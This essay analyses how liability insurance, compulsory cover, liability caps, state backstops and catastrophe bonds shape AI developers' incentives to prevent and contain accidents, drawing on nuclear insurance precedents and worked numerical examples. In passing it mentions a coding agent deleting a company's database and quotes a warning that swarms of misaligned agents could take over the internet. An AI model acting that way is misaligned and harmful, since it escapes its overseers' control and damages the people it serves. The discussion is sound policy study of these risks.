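If silent cover were certain to pay, both companies would deploy an agent that earned $1,000 and did $500,000 of expected harm. But real policies have deductibles and limits, and a large claim usually raises the next premium. A company that isn't sure its insurer will pay also has a reason to be careful. In the table, a 50% chance that the insurer refuses to pay is enough to make the richer deployer take care, though it still deploys the agent too often.

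CSIS worries that the exclusions will slow the adoption of AI. They would lead the richer deployer to give up only deployments that cost society more than they earn, though a risk-averse company might also give up some worthwhile ones. An exclusion does much less to improve the smaller deployer's behavior, and it leaves that deployer's victims with nobody who can pay them in full.

The specialist policy is the best option for society in both cases, but the smaller deployer is judgment-proof and would not choose to buy it. Its customers might require it to. CSIS notes that businesses routinely refuse to work with suppliers who can't prove they have the right insurance. If large companies began asking for proof of AI cover, small deployers would have to satisfy an insurer before selling to them.

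## Compulsory insurance, liability caps and state backstops

Large customers can refuse to deal with an uninsured AI company, but bystanders cannot, so governments may have to require insurance on their behalf. The effect of such a law on precautions depends on what companies are liable for, how much insurance they must carry, and who pays for losses too big for insurers.

Weil and Arnold (2025) warn that insurance does little without liability, in comments from the Institute for Law & AI titled *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. A liability insurer pays only what its customers owe. If a gap in the law, an exemption or weak enforcement means an AI company owes nothing for the harm it does, its insurer expects no claims and has no reason to charge more for a dangerous system. Making the insurance compulsory doesn't help, because premiums still don't reflect the risk.

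The developer in the earlier example has $5 billion in assets and a 2% yearly chance of a $20 billion accident. A safety measure that costs $80 million would halve that chance. With full cover at a risk-based premium, the measure saves the developer $200 million a year. If courts would make it pay for only a tenth of the harm, the measure saves it $20 million a year, with or without insurance, so it won't adopt the measure.

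Some proposals would reduce liability in return for safety checks. CSIS describes an Ohio bill under which courts would presume that a company isn't liable if a licensed verifier had approved its system. A victim could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the company committed intentional misconduct, lied to the verifier or concealed risks. Weil and Arnold object that such exemptions leave companies little reason to take any precaution that the law doesn't expressly require. The companies' insurers would also lose interest in those precautions.

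### The nuclear precedent

In the 1950s American utilities mostly refused to build nuclear reactors without affordable insurance, which insurers did not offer. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which makes a reactor's owner bear all liability for nuclear damage to the public. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also give up most legal defenses. Other property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes who pays the victims.

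| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), in return for a yearly premium | $500 million per site |
| Industry pool | All 95 reactors in the scheme, in equal shares after an accident | Up to $158 million per reactor, or $15.0 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same reactors | Up to 5% more, which brings the total to about $16.3 billion |
| Anything above that | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

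Reactor owners' liability is capped at $16.3 billion. They can spread their payments to the pool over several years, paying no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, so victims of a very large accident could wait more than six years for all the money.

ANI is a pool of insurance companies and the only seller of nuclear liability cover. According to Trout, its engineers inspect each plant and give it an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the premium. The ratings correlate with federal safety reports. Insurers also seem to have judged the overall risk well. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of operating a reactor. A government report had estimated once in 20,000 years, and a 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

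However, the premiums are too small to explain much of the industry's care. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives an average annual premium of about $1.1 million in 2025 for a site with one reactor, or 0.2% of the cover. A 50% surcharge would cost the owner only about $550,000 a year.

The industry pool adds little to an individual owner's incentive. If an accident used up both layers, the owner of a single reactor would pay $165.9 million, about 1% of the total, whether the accident happened at its own plant or someone else's. Cutting the probability of an accident at its plant by one percentage point would save the owner about $1.7 million in expected payments and the public at least $163 million in expected harm. The incentive to contain an accident is just as weak, since each extra dollar of damage above $500 million costs the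 owner about a cent. The pool does give owners a reason to care about one another's safety, because each of them pays for an accident anywhere.

### Three Mile Island and the operators' mutual

One objection is that the worst accident in American nuclear power, the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, happened to an insured operator. Insurers had $140 million of liability cover available and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

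One reply is that a single accident can't show how many there would have been without insurance. A better one is that the strongest form of insurance supervision came after the accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to require owners to insure their own sites, now for at least $1.06 billion. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that the operators own, currently sells this cover. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, reports that NEIL's members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's self-inspection body. An owner that broke with INPO could therefore lose the insurance that federal rules require. When one utility ignored its warnings, INPO sent them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer left as a result.

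This reply is better evidence for giving inspectors power over cover than for risk-based premiums. It also gives no way to separate INPO's effect from that of the stricter federal regulation that followed the accident. But no American nuclear accident has caused public damage above the primary insurance layer, before or since.

The cover for the owner's site also supports self-insurance, because it guarantees money to stabilize and decontaminate a damaged reactor even if the owner is in financial trouble. An AI law could similarly require cover that pays for shutting down a model, investigating the accident and helping victims repair their systems. Most proposals for compulsory AI insurance concentrate on liability and omit such cover.

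### What a liability cap does

Trout argues that a cap on liability need not make developers less careful, because bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose. If lawmakers set the cap well above what developers could pay and require them to insure up to it, developers have more at stake than before. The cap also makes the risk easier to insure. Under Trout's proposal, developers would be strictly liable, up to the cap, for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have.

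The next table tests the argument on the $20 billion accident, using both the safety measure and the earlier containment measure, which halves the harm instead of the probability. The last two rows assume compulsory cover up to the cap, at a fair premium that reflects both measures.

| Developer and rule | Yearly gain from the safety measure | Yearly gain from containment |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion in assets, no cap, no insurance | $50 million | $0 |
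| Able to pay $20 billion, no cap, no insurance | $200 million | $200 million |
| Either developer, cap of $10 billion | $100 million | $0 |
| Either developer, cap of $15 billion | $150 million | $100 million |

Trout is right about the smaller developer, for which even the lower cap doubles the financial reward for prevention. But the same cap halves that reward for a developer that could have paid in full, and leaves it no financial reason to contain an accident. To preserve the whole incentive, lawmakers would have to set the cap above the harm from the worst accident, so it would never limit liability. Trout guesses that a cap much above $200 billion would not make developers more careful and would only reduce their activity. A cap near that level would do little to weaken precautions against a $20 billion accident, but no insurer could cover liability up to the cap.

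Actual nuclear schemes are much smaller. The Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear liability, provides for at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states together, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026). A similar treaty for AI would also have to define an "AI incident", and the definition would probably be disputed, according to the same work.

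Trout would also make the developer's liability exclusive, so nobody else could be liable for a catastrophe. This would let insurers concentrate their capacity on a few companies and save money on litigation, but it would also remove the deployer's liability for careless handling of credentials or poor supervision. Defenders usually argue that developers can reduce the risk more cheaply than deployers, especially as models need less human direction. That seems right for a model's basic behavior, but less so for an accident like PocketOS's, where a digital key with narrower permissions might have prevented it.

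### Two kinds of mandate

Trout compares two possible insurance laws for AI and strongly prefers the narrower one.

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophes |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Allowed | None for attacks on infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction or failures across many AI agents |
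| Captives | Allowed | Not if they insure only their owner |
| Insurer's financial strength | No minimum | High rating required |

Trout expects several insurers to compete for business under the broad mandate. They would charge roughly estimated premiums, wait for claims and exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed. The biggest technology companies would insure through their captives, which are insurers they own, so they would still bear their own losses and their incentives would hardly change.

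That criticism is fair to the extent that the broad mandate is meant to prevent catastrophes, but it may be too harsh about the mandate's potential effect on deployers. A limit of $100 million is ample for most small companies, and compulsory cover worked best in Michigan and Texas, where many firms were small and the harm was frequent. The effect on deployers would depend on whether premiums reflected their safeguards.

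The narrow mandate has a modest direct effect on incentives. With $2 billion of cover at a fair, risk-based premium, the smaller developer's gain from the safety measure rises from $50 million to $70 million, still less than the measure costs. The cover also gives the developer no reason to contain the accident. The mandate adds no incentive for a developer that could pay damages in full.

A high price could make the effect larger. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover. Suppose the developer pays 8% of the limit for its $2 billion policy. The premium is then $160 million, four times the expected claims. If the insurer halves the premium when the probability halves, the safety measure saves $80 million in premium instead of $20 million. That brings the total gain to $130 million, and the developer adopts the measure. But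 much of that premium would reflect how little insurers know, and that part wouldn't fall when one developer improved its safeguards.

Most of Trout's case therefore depends on the kind of insurer the law would create. An insurer with $2 billion at stake in each of a few companies couldn't wait to learn about the risk from claims. It would have to study how accidents might happen, inspect developers and set conditions.

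Companies may also avoid a narrow mandate by designing products that fall outside it. Price-Anderson's industry pool covers only reactors of at least 100 megawatts. A planned NuScale plant would have up to six 77-megawatt reactors in a single pool of water. The plant would be exempt from the industry pool and covered by a single policy of at most $74 million.

### Would the narrow mandate produce a mutual?

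Trout predicts that ordinary insurers wouldn't supply much more than $500 million of coverage to any developer. The developers would then have to form a mutual like NEIL, or the government would force insurers into a joint pool like ANI. Trout prefers a mutual, since it would return surpluses to its members and could borrow their engineers.

The first half of the prediction looks sound. The largest reported AI policy is far below $2 billion, and the nuclear pool offers only $500 million per site after almost 70 years. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report whose 37 authors include Trout and Weil, is more optimistic that AI policies could reach billions of dollars by 2030, but only if the whole industry coordinates. It still proposes special arrangements for catastrophes, possibly including a mutual insurer owned by frontier developers.

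The nuclear history gives weaker support to the second half. ANI's insurers offered coverage under a law that also capped liability and promised government money, so the mandate alone did not persuade them. NEIL serves an industry with dozens of plants, whose owners mostly sold power in different regions and could share their problems with each other. Frontier AI developers are few and compete fiercely. If five of them shared claims equally, each would bear a fifth of the insured loss from its own accident. They might also refuse to let a rival's engineers examine an unreleased model.

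Developers might also comply with the ban on captives through fronting, in which a highly rated insurer issues a $2 billion policy and passes nearly all of the risk to the developer's captive through reinsurance. The developer would still bear that risk unless the law also restricted who could reinsure the policy.

Lawmakers might also relax the rule, because if no cover were available at the deadline, they would otherwise have to stop the country's leading AI companies from operating. Trout accepts that halting AI development for lack of insurance would be a bad outcome. The threat of a forced pool is meant to prevent this, and insurance regulators already have a model for such pools. A forced pool therefore seems the more likely result, provided the government prepares it before the mandate takes effect. A mutual would need more trust between developers than they have so far had to show.

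The mandate could also give insurers a reason to lobby for weaker liability, which would undermine the incentive the mandate was meant to create. Trout replies that a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found little sign that insurers had influenced them.

### A federal backstop

Even $2 billion would cover only a tenth of the $20 billion accident. CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a backstop for the rest, and considers two models, Price-Anderson and the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), which Congress passed in 2002 after insurers withdrew from terrorism cover.

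Under TRIA, the government reinsures terrorism losses without charging a premium. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *How CBO Analyzes Public-Private Risk Sharing in Insurance Markets*, each insurer first pays claims worth 20% of its previous year's premiums in the lines that the act covers, and then 20% of the remainder. The government pays the rest, until total losses reach $100 billion. Afterwards, the government must recover most of its spending through a tax on all commercial policyholders.

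Suppose an insurer with $1 billion in such premiums faces $5 billion of claims. It pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $4.8 billion, a total of $1.16 billion. Preventing the loss is worth 23% as much to the insurer as it would be without TRIA, so the insurer can offer only a much smaller discount for precautions. The later tax doesn't restore the incentive, because careful and careless companies pay it at the same rate.

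CSIS prefers Price-Anderson's layers because the industry pays before the state does. It cites a sketch from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* in which about $500 million of private money pays first, followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions. This would make much more money available to victims, but equal sharing would weaken incentives, as it does in nuclear power. If five developers split everything above $500 million equally, a $20 billion accident would cost the developer that caused it $4.4 billion. The safety measure would then be worth $44 million a year to that developer, and the containment measure $40 million.

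This gives the developer with $5 billion slightly less reason to prevent the accident than it has uninsured, but much more reason to contain it. For a developer that could have paid in full, the rewards for prevention and containment both fall by more than three quarters. The pool could avoid this by charging riskier developers more in advance, or by making the developer at fault pay a larger share.

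CSIS recommends gathering incident data before settling the details of the backstop, and defining in advance what counts as a catastrophe and who certifies it. It adds that the backstop would cost nothing if private insurance developed well enough that the government never had to pay. Even then, the promise of a backstop could make companies less careful, because they decide on precautions before anyone knows whether an accident will happen.

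### Expected rescues

Governments can weaken developers' incentive to take precautions even without promising to cover losses. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that they can't credibly refuse to rescue a critical industry or help the victims of a major disaster. A developer that expects this help will count on taxpayers to cover part of its possible loss. If a developer that could pay $20 billion in damages sees a 50% chance that the government will pay the whole amount instead, the safety measure is worth $100 million to it rather than $200 million.

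The effect on self-insurance can be worse. Suppose the government would cover all the losses from a $20 billion accident but none from a $10 billion one, because the smaller accident wouldn't threaten the economy. A developer that limited the damage to $10 billion would then pay $10 billion more than if it had let the damage reach $20 billion. A partial rescue that applied to accidents of every size would at least not make the larger accident cheaper for the developer.

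State support weakens the incentive to take care when the people who chose the level of care expect to keep their money. The state could help victims without this effect by paying them immediately and then recovering the money from the developer. It could also keep a critical company running while its shareholders lost their investment.

A formal government backstop can improve on a bailout that companies merely expect if it charges them for the protection, but a crude charge does little to encourage care. Trout notes that the government once set nuclear indemnity fees by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed amount. An owner could lower the fee by building a smaller plant, but not by running it more carefully.

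### The state as a risk-based insurer

Trout proposes that the government insure developers against AI disasters too large for private insurers. Every developer that trains a model above a certain size would have to pay a fee for each training run. An agency would estimate the damage from various disasters, and experts, including the developers, would estimate the probability of each disaster in a regular survey.

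Developers would have a reason to understate the risk, so the survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Respondents give their own answer, predict how others will answer, and earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. If 40% of experts say that a risk is above 1% but respondents had predicted that only 25% would, those who said it was above 1% earn a bonus. This rewards honesty because people who sincerely hold a view tend to expect more agreement with it than other people do. The agency could also ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

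The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with many backers. Under the usual formula, a project that receives $4 million from one developer gets nothing extra, while one that receives $1 million from each of four developers gets another $12 million. The added money addresses the problem that research helps competitors who didn't pay for it.

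Unlike any form of liability, such a fee works even if nobody would be left to pay after the disaster. How much care it encourages depends on the survey question. Trout's sample question concerns the probability of a disaster from a model trained with a given amount of computing power. A fee based on that answer would discourage large training runs, but it would charge two equally large developers the same amount, however different their safeguards. It would repeat the fault in the nuclear fees. For the fee to reward prevention or containment, the experts would have to judge each developer separately, using much of the information that developers now keep secret.

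Weil and colleagues instead recommend larger punitive damages, which a court would add when a smaller accident revealed a risk of an uninsurable one. Trout doubts that judges and juries could reliably estimate the connection between the smaller accident and the uninsurable risk, and thinks developers might spend the money on lawyers. Punitive damages can reflect what a particular developer did, but courts can award them only after such an accident has happened.

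### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could supply some of the money that insurers can't. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds like those that cover hurricanes. Investors would put money into a separate company, which would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay the investors a yearly return. If a defined disaster occurred, the money would go towards the losses instead of back to the investors.

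AI Frontiers assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and demand a return of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their payments would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. That cover could grow to several billion dollars, but at first it would meet at most 2.5% of the losses from a $20 billion accident. Investors may also be wary because an AI disaster would probably reduce the value of their technology shares at the same time.

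To encourage prevention, each developer would pay more or less according to an independent safety index. This would face the same difficulties as any risk-based premium. The condition for payment, known as the trigger, also affects containment.

| Trigger | Effect on containment |
|---|---|
| A court awards damages against the developer | The developer gains little from reducing losses that the bond would pay |
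| A measurable event happens, and the bond pays a fixed sum | The developer keeps the saving from any harm it prevents after the event |
| Losses across the industry pass a threshold | A developer near the threshold can gain from more damage |

The fixed sum works like the policy in Ehrlich and Becker's model, and it could reach victims faster than a court award. But it is difficult to choose an event that reliably indicates a catastrophe. AI Frontiers also warns that an industry-wide trigger would weaken incentives by spreading the cost of one developer's failure over all developers.

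### When less self-protection is better

Lakdawalla and Zanjani (2002), in *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism*, show that a fall in precautions can be a benefit of subsidized insurance when those precautions shift the danger onto somebody else. Economists usually treat such a fall as a drawback.

Suppose terrorists will attack one of two similar office towers. If one owner hires visible guards, the chance of an attack on that tower might fall from 50% to 20%, while the chance for the other rises to 80%. That owner gains, but society has paid for guards and still suffers an attack. Guards benefit society only to the extent that they make an attack less likely to succeed. Lakdawalla and Zanjani find that owners would choose the right amount of protection if they ignored its effect on where terrorists strike and treated an attack like an earthquake.

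A government can't easily tax every guard and fence, but it can subsidize insurance, which reduces owners' incentive to protect themselves. In the model, some subsidy is always worthwhile when protection diverts attacks to other targets and insurance replaces protection. If the state pays half of every premium, a precaution that would have cut the premium by $40,000 saves the owner only $20,000. A fixed contribution per dollar of cover preserves the full $40,000 saving, so it discourages protection less.

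The argument reverses when criminals can't see the protection. Lojack, a hidden device for tracking stolen cars, discourages thieves from stealing any car, because they don't know which ones have it. Owners then buy too little protection, and subsidized insurance would lead them to buy even less.

For AI, the argument could justify some subsidy for potential victims of attacks, such as banks whose visible defenses send attackers to other banks. It may be weak even there, because Lakdawalla and Zanjani assume that attackers have limited resources, while someone with cheap AI agents may be able to attack every bank at once. The argument doesn't support subsidizing cover for accidents, since stronger safeguards on one company's coding agent don't cause another company's agent to delete a database. It applies only partly to developers' safeguards against misuse, which may send some attackers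 to a rival's model but also stop those who can't find a good substitute.

### China's use of insurance to speed adoption

China's government is promoting AI insurance mainly to encourage the use of AI. On March 2, 2026, four government bodies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology, with AI among the priorities. CSIS reports that the guidelines call for specialized policies and a national system of risk reserves, starting in the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta. The state-controlled insurer PICC already covers some claims that AI-generated content infringes copyright or misuses a person's image.

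Premiums for technology insurance reportedly grew by about 44% in 2025, against 7.4% for the whole insurance industry. This growth in insurance doesn't show that AI has become safer. If the reserves make cover cheap for everyone, companies will use more AI and have less reason to prevent or contain accidents, but precautions could improve if insurers use the reserves to offer larger policies at risk-based prices. However, CSIS also notes that Chinese insurers face limited exposure to lawsuits. Where companies seldom have to pay for the harm they do, even an accurate premium gives them little reason to be careful.

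## Whether insurance would lead developers to withhold dangerous capabilities

Withholding a capability requires little direct spending, but the developer loses revenue, and loses customers to rivals that offer the capability. An insurer can compare the bill for a safety test with the premium discount it offers, but only the developer knows roughly how much a withheld capability would have earned. The insurer therefore can't easily tell how large a discount would persuade the developer to withhold it.

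Some releases are also permanent. A developer can withdraw a model it offers over the internet, but once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, people who have copied them can keep using the model and strip out its safeguards. If published weights add one percentage point a year, for ten years, to the chance of a $20 billion accident, the expected harm is about $2 billion, but the premium for a one-year policy reflects only $200 million of it. When the insurer raises the price in the second year, the developer can no longer reduce the risk. A far-sighted developer would count all ten premiums before publishing, but one that planned to drop its cover, or might not exist in five years, would count fewer.

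Much of the harm would come through crimes committed by people other than the developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, names cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the serious risks of AI. The criminals will seldom have enough money to compensate their victims, so what an insurer expects to pay depends on whether courts hold the developer liable. The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview with Gabriel Weil, discusses how the law should divide responsibility among model creators, application developers and users.

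### A capability that earns $150 million a year

Suppose the developer with $5 billion in assets could release a capability that would earn $150 million a year and add one percentage point to the yearly chance of $20 billion of harm. The release would therefore add $200 million a year in expected harm. As before, the developer is risk-neutral and strictly liable. The last column assumes that the developer would also lose $100 million a year of other business to a rival if it withheld the capability.

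| Developer and insurance | Expected yearly cost of releasing | Releases it? | Releases it if a rival would gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion in assets, no insurance | $50 million | Yes | Yes |
| $5 billion in assets, $2 billion of cover, risk-based premium | $70 million | Yes | Yes |
| $5 billion in assets, $20 billion of cover, risk-based premium | $200 million | No | Yes |
| Able to pay $20 billion, no insurance | $200 million | No | Yes |
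| Either developer, $20 billion of cover, fixed premium | $0 | Yes | Yes |

Full cover at a risk-based premium leads the smaller developer to withhold the capability, but cover limited to $2 billion does not. The limit would have to be above $10 billion. The richer developer would withhold the capability without insurance, so insurance can only make things worse, and a fixed premium does so by removing the developer's reason to withhold. If $100 million of other business is at stake, releasing is worth $250 million, and neither developer withholds the capability under any of these arrangements.

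The developer may also be able to release the capability with safeguards instead of withholding it. Suppose safeguards costing $60 million a year would cut the added chance of harm from 1% to 0.3%. With full cover, a guarded release costs $120 million ($60 million for safeguards and $60 million for the premium) and leaves the developer with a $30 million profit. With $2 billion of cover, the safeguards would save the developer only $49 million, less than they cost, so it releases the capability without them. High coverage limits may therefore lead developers to restrict releases more often than they withhold capabilities.

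The example leaves out benefits to users that the developer can't charge for. If those benefits were worth $80 million a year, society would gain $30 million from the release of the unguarded capability, and the fully insured developer would be wrong to withhold it. The same capability might also help defenders. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious uses of AI. The example also leaves out the developer's reputation, its future profits and the insurer's loading.

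The most important assumption is that the developer pays for all the harm. If a criminal used the capability and a court assigned the developer a quarter of the blame, the developer might owe only $5 billion, which it can just afford. Its expected cost would then be $50 million with or without insurance, and it would release the capability even if the law required $20 billion of cover. In some American states, a victim can collect the whole sum from any wrongdoer who can pay, so a developer's insurer would have much more reason to care about misuse in those states.

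### Competition between developers

Suppose two identical developers could each release the capability, and both are fully insured at a risk-based premium. If only one releases it, that developer takes $100 million of business from the other. The table shows one developer's yearly gain or loss.

| | Rival withholds | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer withholds | $0 | −$100 million |
| Developer releases | +$50 million | −$50 million |

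Each developer is $50 million better off releasing the capability, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release it and each loses $50 million, although both would have preferred that neither did. An accurate premium does not prevent this, because it charges a developer for the harm it causes but does not offset the loss of customers if it withholds the capability. Its rival would gain those customers, so the loss mostly cancels out for society.

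People in the industry describe this problem in similar terms. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic has argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but achieve little else (quoted in Downes, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026).

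Amodei thinks competition can also reward restraint. In the November essay, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. Amodei says those companies then take more interest in the practice. If a reputation for restraint were worth $60 million a year, the developer's net gain from releasing the capability would be only $190 million, and a fully insured developer would withhold it. Amodei accepts that commercial pressure in the other direction is "very real" and that this strategy works best for the leading company, which speeds up the whole field by staying ahead.

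An insurer that covered both developers could solve the problem by refusing to cover the capability for either of them. Trout makes a similar point about fire insurance. A homeowner gets only part of the benefit of a fireproof house, because it also protects the neighbors, but an insurer that covers the whole street gets most of the benefit. A mutual owned by AI developers would be in the same position as that insurer. Trout notes that American law exempts insurers from much of federal antitrust law unless they organize a boycott, so a mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a company. Refusing to cover a capability for any member would probably be easier to defend.

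Such a mutual could not stop developers outside it, such as a Chinese company that did not need its cover, from releasing the capability. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that international coordination is probably necessary, because making the risks very small would take many years of slower development and the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

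### The argument that insurance weakens restraint

The pessimistic argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers withhold dangerous capabilities partly because they fear having to pay for the harm.
2. A liability policy takes over some of those payments.
3. When a developer releases a capability, its premium rises by less than the claims the insurer should expect from it.
4. So an insured developer has less reason to withhold the capability.

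Insurance can remove the most restraint from developers that could have paid for the harm in full. In the example, liability alone was enough to prevent the richer developer's release. Insurance has less restraint to remove from the smaller developer, which has few assets, because liability costs it only $50 million of the $200 million of expected harm.

Another objection, that policies are too small to matter, is a good one for rare catastrophes, since a policy like OpenAI's would pay only a small fraction of a $20 billion loss. But some capabilities cause many small losses instead. One that led to 50 lawsuits a year for $4 million each would also cause $200 million of harm, and a $300 million policy could pay for all of it. The insurer would notice these claims quickly, though, and raise the price at renewal, so moral hazard is largest for the harms that insurers learn to price most easily.

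The premise about premiums is easier to defend. An insurer can see that a developer has released a capability, but underwriters still know too little about AI models to estimate how much one capability adds to expected claims. They may also be unable to change the price until the policy ends. But the pessimist would be partly right even if the premise were false. As an earlier section explained, voluntarily insuring a capability never makes a profit-seeking company more willing to withhold it, even at a perfectly accurate price.

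### The argument that insurance strengthens restraint

The optimistic argument needs more premises:

1. Without insurance, a developer bears less than the full expected harm of a capability.
2. An insurer with enough money at stake would charge for that harm, or refuse to cover it.
3. The developer can't do without the insurer.
4. Paying the charge, or losing the cover, would cost more than the capability earns.
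5. So the developer withholds the capability.

The richest developers could pay for a $20 billion accident, but the first premise still applies to the much larger losses that Amodei has warned of. In a passage that Downes quotes, he worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet and do "hundreds of billions of dollars" of damage. Anthropic reported $131 billion on hand in October and then raised $81 billion in its stock market debut, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Even if it had spent none of this, it could not pay for $300 billion of damage.

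A developer may also misjudge the risk. Trout suspects a winner's curse, in which the company most willing to race ahead is the one that most underestimates the chance of disaster. An independent insurer could correct this, but insurers competing for the same customer face the same problem, since the lowest quote tends to come from whichever insurer underestimates the risk most. Insurers must hold capital against large losses, however, which gives them a reason for caution that a startup lacks.

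The second premise holds only if the insurer would pay for the harm. It fails if the developer owes nothing because it took reasonable care, or if the criminal who misused the model bears most of the blame. It also fails for any harm above the policy limit.

Customers might make insurance indispensable even if the law doesn't. CSIS even says that, for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. Trout attributes the growth of AI insurance startups to companies that want to buy AI products but can't judge whether they are safe. If a hospital's insurer will cover only certain models, developers have a reason to make their models acceptable to the insurer.

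Deployers' insurers may push developers toward reliable products without making them withhold capabilities that mainly help criminals. A hospital's insurer, for example, cares whether a model gives wrong doses or deletes patient records, because the hospital would make a claim. It has little reason to care whether the same model could help a stranger make a pathogen, since the hospital would owe nothing to the stranger's victims. Only a developer's own liability insurer would have a reason to ask the developer to withhold such capabilities, and the largest developers have enough money to go without liability insurance unless the law requires it.

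Whether the charge would exceed the capability's earnings depends on the capability and on competition. A developer might give up a feature that earns $150 million, but it would be much less likely to give up the general coding ability that makes its model both valuable and useful to hackers. If that ability earned $10 billion a year, a 1% chance of harm would justify withholding it only if the harm exceeded $1 trillion, which is far more than any insurer could cover.

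### Harms that no policy can pay for

In an interview with Filan (2024), *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil names three cases in which a developer could not compensate its victims: human extinction, the collapse of the legal system, and harm larger than any plausible insurance policy. Nobody would be left to make a claim after extinction, so the fair premium for that risk is zero, and a fully insured developer would get no discount for reducing it. The developer's managers have a personal reason for caution because they would die too, but they would bear only a tiny share of the loss.

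Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from such cases, in which a catastrophe is too severe for compensation. As a remedy, Weil proposes the punitive damages mentioned earlier, which a court would add after a smaller accident.

Suppose a different capability also earns $150 million a year. It carries a 1% yearly chance of a near miss that does $100 million of harm, and a 0.01% chance of a disaster that does $2 trillion. The expected harm is $1 million a year from near misses and $200 million from disasters. With $20 billion of cover at a risk-based premium, the developer with $5 billion would release the capability, because its expected cost would be less than $4 million. Neither it nor its insurer could pay for most of the harm from a disaster.

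To charge the developer for the disaster, a court would have to add $20 billion in punitive damages to the award for each near miss. A 1% chance each year of paying $20 billion has an expected cost of $200 million a year, which is enough to make the developer withhold the capability. Without insurance, however, the developer could pay no more than $5 billion, so it would expect to lose only about $50 million a year and would release the capability. The punitive damages therefore deter the release only if insurance covers them, and some American states don't allow insurers to pay punitive damages.

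The award would also be 200 times the compensation. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that courts are reluctant to award high multiples and that victims must normally prove something like malice or recklessness to win punitive damages. Weil argues for dropping that requirement because compensation alone deters too little. If courts limited punitive damages to nine times the compensation, those damages would add only $9 million a year to the developer's expected cost.

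A developer could also prevent the near misses and leave the risk of disaster unchanged. If a $10 million safeguard did this, it would save the developer about $200 million a year in expected damages. To avoid this, Weil would award punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. This limit would remove the reward for a safeguard that prevents only near misses. In the example, however, it would also remove the punitive damages, so the developer would again pay almost nothing for the risk of disaster. Weil accepts that the proposal doesn't work for disasters that are unlikely to follow a near miss.

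### Cover that rises with dangerous capabilities

Weil proposes combining punitive damages with compulsory insurance. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) describes a strict liability framework in which the required insurance cover increases with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Unlike a uniform requirement, this gives developers a reason to limit those capabilities.

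Suppose the developer already has a 1% yearly chance of a $20 billion accident, and the first capability would raise it to 2%. Suppose also that the law requires $2 billion of insurance for ordinary models and $20 billion for models with the capability.

| Cover the law requires | Yearly cost without the capability | Yearly cost with it | Cost of releasing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion for every model | $70 million | $140 million | $70 million |
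| $20 billion for every model | $200 million | $400 million | $200 million |
| $2 billion, rising to $20 billion with the capability | $70 million | $400 million | $330 million |

Under the rising requirement, the developer withholds the capability even if a rival would take $100 million of its business. But $130 million of the cost of releasing it comes from a risk the developer already posed and had left its victims to bear. The rule would therefore discourage a developer from releasing even a capability that earned $300 million and caused only $200 million in expected harm, and it would leave ordinary models underinsured.

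Someone would have to decide which models have the capability. If a developer's own tests could raise its costs fivefold, the developer would have a strong reason to test less thoroughly. Independent testing would reduce this problem. Ortutay reports that Amodei's proposals for legislation include mandatory testing by government agencies or organizations they license.

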